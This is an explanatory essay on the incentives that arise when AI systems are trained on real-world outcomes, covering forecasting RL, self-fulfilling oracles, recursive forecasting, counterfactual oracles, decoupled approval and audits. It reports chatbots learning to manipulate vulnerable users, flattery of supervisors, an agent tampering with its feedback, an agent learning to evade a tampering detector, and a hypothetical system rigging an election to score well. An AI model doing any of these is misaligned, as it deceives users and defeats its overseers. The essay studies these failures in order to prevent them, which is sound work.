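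Random assignment deals with much of this problem. In the Kenyan trial of a clinical AI tool, for example, the group without the tool shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. But random assignment measures an average effect across many cases, so a developer grading a single answer still has to estimate what would have happened without it. A simulator can run the same firm through a year with and without the advice, keeping the recession or boom the same in both runs. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on how well the simulator represents the ways the advice could affect the firm.

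### When the output has changed the judge

A later judge may also have different preferences, and the AI system may have helped to change them. Carroll and colleagues treat each set of preferences as a separate way of scoring the same events. Let xₜ be what happens on day t, and let θₜ be the person's preferences on that day. In simplified form, three possible scores for a period ending on day T are:

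Earlier self: Σ R(xₜ, θ₀)

Later self: Σ R(xₜ, θ_T)

Self of the moment: Σ R(xₜ, θₜ)

R is the score that a set of preferences gives to a day's events. The earlier self scores every day by the preferences held at the start, and the later self by those held at the end. Ordinary user ratings are closest to the self of the moment, since people rate each answer by what they want at the time. A system trained on these ratings can get higher ratings overall by making a person easier to please early on, because that raises all the later ones.

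Suppose that, over a year, a video service can keep showing a viewer the usual mix, gradually introduce classical music, or draw the viewer into conspiracy theories. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| What the service shows | Earlier self | Later self | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual mix | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Classical music | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

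The earlier self prefers the usual mix. Grading by that preference protects the viewer from the conspiracy theories but also rules out the music, which the viewer would have come to love. The later self prefers the conspiracy theories because the service has turned the viewer into someone who enjoys them, so grading by the later self's preference rewards the most harmful influence of the three.

The music has the higher average only because the earlier self objects so strongly to the conspiracy theories. If the service started with milder videos and the earlier self gave them a 4, not realizing where they led, the conspiracy theories would average 7 and beat the music. The developer could instead require both selves to rate a change at least as highly as the usual mix. This would rule out the conspiracy theories, with or without the milder start, but it would also rule out the music, which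 the earlier self rates one point below the usual mix.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. They found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious, and suggested there may be no straightforward solution.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by telling the judge what happened over the year but having it grade those events by a requirement that the user set at the start. The shoppers in the RLHS study did something like this when they rated the chatbot again, because their requirement stayed the same and only their knowledge of the product changed. This works less well for education or therapy, where people often can't say in advance what they will come to value.

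A system may also influence only some of its judges. In a 2024 test by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating the others normally, so a developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. The researchers tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

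The finding that chatbots learn to single out vulnerable users still seems to depend mainly on small models and simulated people, and later evidence is less direct. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that short-term user feedback can help make a widely used chatbot behave worse, but not that the chatbot singled out vulnerable people. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 examined the model's beliefs about its grader, not its influence on users.

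## Using real outcomes without rewarding influence over them

Forecasting is the easiest place to use real outcomes safely, because many forecasts, such as those of the weather, can't change what they predict.

### Training on questions that events have settled

Developers usually grade a forecast by its squared error, or Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (p − y)². Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters score best on average when they report their honest probabilities. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30.

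Waiting for new events would be slow, so developers can ask the model about events that happened after its training data ended. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then added 100,000 computer-generated questions. They gave their 14-billion-parameter model only news headlines from before a chosen date and tested it on 1,265 later questions. In the table, calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

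| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat the much larger o1 but not the market. In a simulation, its bets against Polymarket prices still earned $52 on a total stake of $433, almost all of it on questions where the market was close to 50%.

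Later work found similar gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that took anywhere from days to several weeks to resolve. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger scored 0.211. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's background research and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points.

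Bad reasoning often leads to the right answer on yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used about 52,000 open questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A lucky guess is much less likely on open questions. But the questions needed careful filtering because some revealed their own answers, and a model trained on the unfiltered ones became worse at forecasting.

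The most recent results come from *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small open model that searches the web for itself, using 2,113 questions and only material published at least a week before each answer. On new questions the model scored 0.254, where lower is better, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. The researchers had picked questions on which the market was undecided, and they hid the market's prices, which scored 0.189 as forecasts. Training did reduce the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, so the gain was mostly in how well its confidence matched the outcomes.

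In all these studies, the events were over before the model made its forecasts, so the forecasts couldn't affect them. *Future-as-Label* also hides the forecasts from the language model that determines what happened, much as RLHS hides the conversation from its world model. The forecaster could still exploit the language model's regular mistakes. The main limit is time, because to train a model on three-year forecasts this way, developers would need one whose data ended three years ago.

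### Forecasts that make themselves true

The protection ends when people read forecasts and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle forecasts a company's profit, and investors and customers respond to what it publishes:

profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast

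If a company would have earned 6 on its own and the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training on published forecasts and their outcomes would push the oracle towards 10.5. Its forecast would then be perfectly accurate, but nobody would find out what the company would have earned on its own.

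Accuracy scores can also reward a forecaster for making events more certain. If publishing a probability p makes the event's true probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. Suppose depositors are so nervous that publishing a 50% chance of a bank's failure makes failure 50% likely, and publishing 95% makes it 95% likely. The expected scores are 0.25 and 0.0475, so the forecaster does better by publishing 95%.

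*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle can more easily find a self-fulfilling answer when it has more freedom in choosing its words. People who ask about future dangers want the opposite, a warning that turns out false because they acted on it.

Redwood Research gives an example in which AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will remain cautious for the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and speeds up, so the forecast comes true largely because the companies read it.

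### What waiting costs

Developers who want to train on new events have to wait for them to happen. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a delay of one day. Each evening a model searches the web and forecasts 500 events due the next day, and the system stores the model's searches and answers. The following evening the system looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and updates the model. After eight days, three small open models had become more accurate and better calibrated.

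A model changes little in a day, but after six months the grades arrive for an outdated one. RL updates normally assume that the current model wrote the answer. If an older version wrote it, developers can correct for this by weighting the update by

probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer then

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and each has become 1% less likely. The answer's weight is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so its grade hardly affects training. Answers that have become more likely can get very large weights. Common algorithms limit the weights to keep training stable, but the limited weights no longer fully correct for changes in the model. The old answers may also be less useful for training, because the current model may make different mistakes.

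Waiting longer to measure outcomes also adds noise. If advice raises a firm's profit by 1 while unrelated events shift the profit up or down by about 3 each month, the accumulated noise after t months is typically 3√t. To estimate the advice's effect to within about 0.5, a developer would need about 36 cases if it measured profit after one month and 432 if it measured after a year.

Noisy outcomes can damage training in less obvious ways. Turtel and colleagues first used an algorithm that compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. This made a disastrous forecast count little more than a slightly poor one, and the model became overconfident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or mixed Chinese with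 English.

A late grade also tends to cover many actions at once. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in some problems, learning from the final outcome alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from feedback on every step. For example, a person opening a lock with ten two-way switches needs at most ten corrections if told after each switch whether it is right, but may have to try 1,024 combinations if told only whether the lock opened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, accordingly recommends that researchers report which of a forecasting agent's actions receive credit.

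Theoretical results are more hopeful for simpler cases such as bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2013 that a delay in seeing rewards adds to the regret by an amount that depends on how many choices are still awaiting results if the average rewards stay fixed, but multiplies the regret if the rewards can change arbitrarily.

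For example, suppose one kind of advice is better than another by 0.1, an assistant advises one customer a day, and outcomes take 180 days to arrive. Until the first outcome arrives, the assistant can only choose at random, so it loses 0.05 a day on average, or 9 in total. The loss from the delay stays at about 9 even if the assistant then works for ten years, but it rises to 9,000 with 1,000 customers a day. The result also assumes that today's advice doesn't change tomorrow's problem, which is false if the advice makes a firm dependent on the assistant.

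Early proxies can shorten the wait for long-term results. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang showed in 2019 how to combine several short-term results to predict a long-term one. For a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method works if the programme affects the long-term result only through the short-term ones.

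Training a system on a proxy can reward it for raising the proxy without improving the outcome the proxy is meant to predict. Suppose firms that still use their new accounting software after a month usually gain 5 units over the year, while firms that have dropped it gain 1. If half of the firms still use it, the predicted average gain is 3. An assistant might raise that share to 90% by recommending software that is hard to leave. The predicted average gain would then rise to 4.6, though the firms would be no better off.

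### Grading each forecast by the next one

In April 2026, Redwood Research proposed recursive forecasting, a different way to grade long-range forecasts early. It replaces a single three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts. To forecast the November election, the developers ask the model in August to predict the answer it will give in September. In September they ask it to predict its October answer, and in October they ask who will win. They grade each answer against the next one, and the last answer against the election result.

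Suppose the model gives a candidate chances of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.80, and the candidate wins.

| Forecast made on | Forecast | Compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.55 | 0.62, the September forecast | 0.0049 |
| 7 September | 0.62 | 0.80, the October forecast | 0.0324 |
| 7 October | 0.80 | 1, the result | 0.04 |

The election result indirectly gives the model a reason to forecast honestly at every step in the chain. In October, the model does best by forecasting the election honestly. In September, it should therefore expect its October forecast to be honest, and its best prediction of that forecast is its own honest estimate of the result. The same reasoning applies in August.

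Grading the August forecast directly against the result would give an error of 0.45², or 0.2025, much more than the three links' total of 0.0773. The direct error is larger because all three changes were upward. For unbiased forecasts, upward and downward changes balance out over many questions, and the two totals are equal on average.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard RL technique, works in much the same way. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s, and corrects it using the next situation, s′:

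V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The election example has no reward r before the result and no discounting, so γ is 1. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the August estimate moves towards the September forecast, not the result, going from 0.55 to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.55) = 0.557. The result affects forecasts like the August one only gradually, over many similar questions, as each forecast is updated towards the next one.

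Temporal-difference learning is meant to teach a system to predict, though, while recursive forecasting is meant to get good answers from a system that can already predict but cares only about rewards that come soon. Redwood Research hopes that explaining the arrangement to such a system might be enough, even before any training. But the system would have to believe the explanation. If it suspected it was in a test with no real reward at the end, it might go back to writing forecasts that merely look good. The method also doesn't help with a system that wants to please its user and doesn't care about reward.

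Biases can build up along the chain. Suppose a forecaster expects the next forecast to be m but slightly prefers optimistic answers, so it chooses p to maximize −(p − m)² + 0.1p. It will then report p = m + 0.05. If the candidate's true chance is 0.60, the October forecast is 0.65, the September forecast is 0.70 and the August forecast is 0.75. With a logarithmic score instead of squared error, the bias can grow exponentially. Training should correct this because every biased link produces an error. But the August forecast misses the September one by only 0.05 on average, which is easy to overlook among ordinary changes in the polls, and the October bias has to disappear before the earlier ones can.

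The last grade is the weak point, because without it the forecaster could give any answers that agreed with one another. Redwood Research advises developers to use the method only for questions that will resolve well before any AI system could take control of the rewards. Measuring the result poorly causes similar trouble. If developers asked which method of auditing AI systems would work best, and tested this on artificially misaligned models, the forecaster would have reason to recommend a method that worked on those models, even if it failed on models with real misalignment. Redwood Research also warns against training another system to get high forecasts, since that system might learn to tamper with whatever decides the result.

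Whether short links remove the long-term incentive depends on what the system can do between forecasts. Nothing after 7 September affects the grade for the August forecast, so the system has no direct incentive in August to influence who wins. But the September forecast is an estimate of who will win, so the system can still improve its August grade by changing the candidates' chances. Suppose it forecasts 0.95 in August and, within the month, arranges for the rival to miss the deadline to appear on the ballot. The September forecast will then also be about 0.95, and the system will receive an almost perfect grade two months before the vote.

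Short links do rule out some plans. Nothing the system does after 7 September can improve the August grade, and neither can any effect it fails to foresee in September. Redwood Research thinks a system couldn't easily shape events just by answering the same question repeatedly, but that preventing such influence could become much harder if the system also acted in the world between forecasts. Using a later forecast as a grade is a little like the approval in MONA, except that the forecast comes after a month of observed consequences.

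### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Recursive forecasting shortens the path from an output to its grade, and other methods try to cut it. The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke answers every question, but occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and grades the answer. In all other cases the oracle receives a reward of 0, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. If E is 1 when the machine hides the answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

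R = E × accuracy score

A manipulative answer can work only if somebody reads it, and the oracle gets no reward for answers that are read. Since the oracle has no advance information about whether its answer will be hidden, it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 imaginary companies, using the profit formula above and a small neural network. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because a company due to earn 6 earned 7.8 after people read the forecast. The oracle's predictions can therefore be wrong once people read them, but this is an advantage for a warning. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse, and engineers read this and repair the bridge, the false prediction has helped prevent the collapse and the oracle is not penalized for it.

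If the machine hides 1% of answers, however, collecting 10,000 grades takes a million questions, and some of the hidden answers will be warnings that nobody receives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. People then see every real warning, but the answers depend on how good that model is.

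The method fails if hidden answers can still affect their grades, for example if the oracle can manipulate the automatic grader. It also fails, less obviously, if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. They will read and act on the second answer. The first oracle would then have to predict the effects of that answer, so its forecast would no longer describe a world without oracles.

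### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled approval prevents an action from influencing the supervisor's feedback on it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to adjust only the action the agent asked about.

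Suppose an assistant can give plain advice, which deserves a 6, or flattery, which deserves a 3. Flattery also puts the supervisor in such a good mood that they rate everything 5 points higher.

| What the assistant does | Rating if it asks about plain advice | Rating if it asks about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives plain advice | 6 | 3 |
| Flatters | 11 | 8 |

Ordinary training uses the rating of whatever the assistant did, so it reinforces flattery (rated 8) over plain advice (rated 6). With decoupled approval, plain advice is 3 points ahead in both rows because the supervisor's good mood raises both ratings equally.

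Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. Under ordinary RL, the agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected few apples. When it optimized approval one step at a time, without decoupling, it tampered in 18%. With decoupling, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had trained on feedback it couldn't alter and so had no reason to move the blocks. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing one step at a time, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval was unusually good because the researchers calculated it from an agent with access to the true rewards.

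The guarantee fails when an action raises only its own rating. If flattery convinces the supervisor that flattery is good, without improving the rating for plain advice, the lower row of the table becomes 6 and 8. An assistant that flatters with probability q then receives an average rating of 3 + 5q when it asks about flattery, which is higher than the 6 for plain advice if q is above 0.6. The method might still work if the assistant rarely flatters at first, but it would reinforce flattery that was already common.

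Decoupling also limits the use of hindsight. Since the agent asks about an action it may not have taken, the supervisor usually has no outcome to look at and must imagine one.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues allow outcomes to affect the score, but leave out effects that pass through the delicate parts of the world, such as a person's beliefs. In their path-specific objectives, developers choose a default action and estimate what the delicate part would have been like under it. They then score the agent's action as if the delicate part had stayed that way:

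score = result of the action, with the delicate part as it would be under the default

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. Ordinary training favours pushing. The path-specific score treats the person as still standing there whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent uses the short path. For the accounting assistant, developers could estimate how the firm would have rated the year if its owner had never read the assistant's reports.

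This requires estimating something that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't generally reveal these effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. Developers also have to know which parts of the world are delicate.

Even with a perfect estimate, ordinary side effects can cause harm. In a simulated recommendation service, the method slowed changes in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy. The simulated users still drifted because they came to like whatever the service showed them, and even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

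### Advice that works through its effects

All three methods have trouble with advice, which is valuable because of what people do after reading it. If a doctor never reads an oracle's recommendation, the patient's recovery shows only what would have happened without it. Decoupled approval has the same problem whenever nobody carries out the action the supervisor rates. Path-specific objectives can remove the benefit along with the harm. If a tutoring system's score treated the student's understanding as delicate and held it fixed, the score would leave out most of the tutor's purpose.

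Developers can sometimes turn advice into forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will give useful answers about whether a treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. An assistant could similarly forecast a firm's profit with each of three accounting packages. In some cases the forecasts would be hidden, and the firm would choose a package at random. The grader would score the assistant only in those cases, by comparing the firm's profit with the forecast for the chosen package, so the assistant would gain nothing by promoting a favourite. But some firms would get a package that suited them badly, and the grade would not measure any help the assistant gave by explaining the choice.

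For questions such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in how well they do. If the recommended project scores 7 and the random one scores 4, the reward is 3. This shows whether the advice helped, and luck that affects both projects cancels out. However, people read and follow the answer, so the oracle again has a reason to influence what happens. The only protection is that it must choose from a short list of answers that the funder already considers safe.

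### Fixed dates and audits

Developers can also accept that the AI will have some incentive to influence events, and limit how long that incentive lasts. They can do this by setting a fixed evaluation date, but they then lose information about later harm, such as the coding assistant's faults that take time to appear.

It also loses cases that haven't been settled by the date. The *FutureWorld* system looks up each result once, on the evening after the forecast, and discards the question if it finds no result. Over five days this removed an average of 35.65% of the questions, although some answers would have appeared soon afterward.

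Settled questions can be misleading when others are still unresolved. Suppose there are 100 questions in January about whether something will happen by December. By July, 20 of the events have happened and the other 80 questions are still open. Every settled question has the answer yes, so a model trained only on those would learn to forecast yes every time. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by using only questions whose original deadline had passed.

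Choosing the grading date at random would make developers less likely to miss faults that appear just after a fixed deadline. In the earlier coding example, sound code earned 2, while a shortcut earned 3, minus 5 if its fault appeared in time. A grade given at six months would miss a fault that appears after 14 months. If developers instead chose a date at random from months 1 to 18, they would catch it with a probability of 4/18. The shortcut's average grade would then be 3 − 5 × 4/18, or about 1.9, slightly below that of the sound code. The drawback is that the assistant might gain by influencing events for up to 18 months.

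Audits avoid this incentive, because developers examine what happened to a sample of outputs but never train on the findings. Uesato and colleagues provide some evidence for keeping checks separate from training. They trained a detector to recognize tampering, and it caught all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they used the detector to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system.

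Developers who rely on an audit give up the chance to learn directly from the failures it finds. The findings may also be about a model that is six months old. And if developers keep training new models until one passes, the audit becomes a form of selection. Suppose that 10% of models are sound and always pass, and the other 90% are faulty and pass 5% of the time. A developer who trains one model and abandons it if it fails has a 4.5% chance of releasing a faulty one, while a developer who keeps training new models until one passes has about a 31% chance (0.045/0.145).
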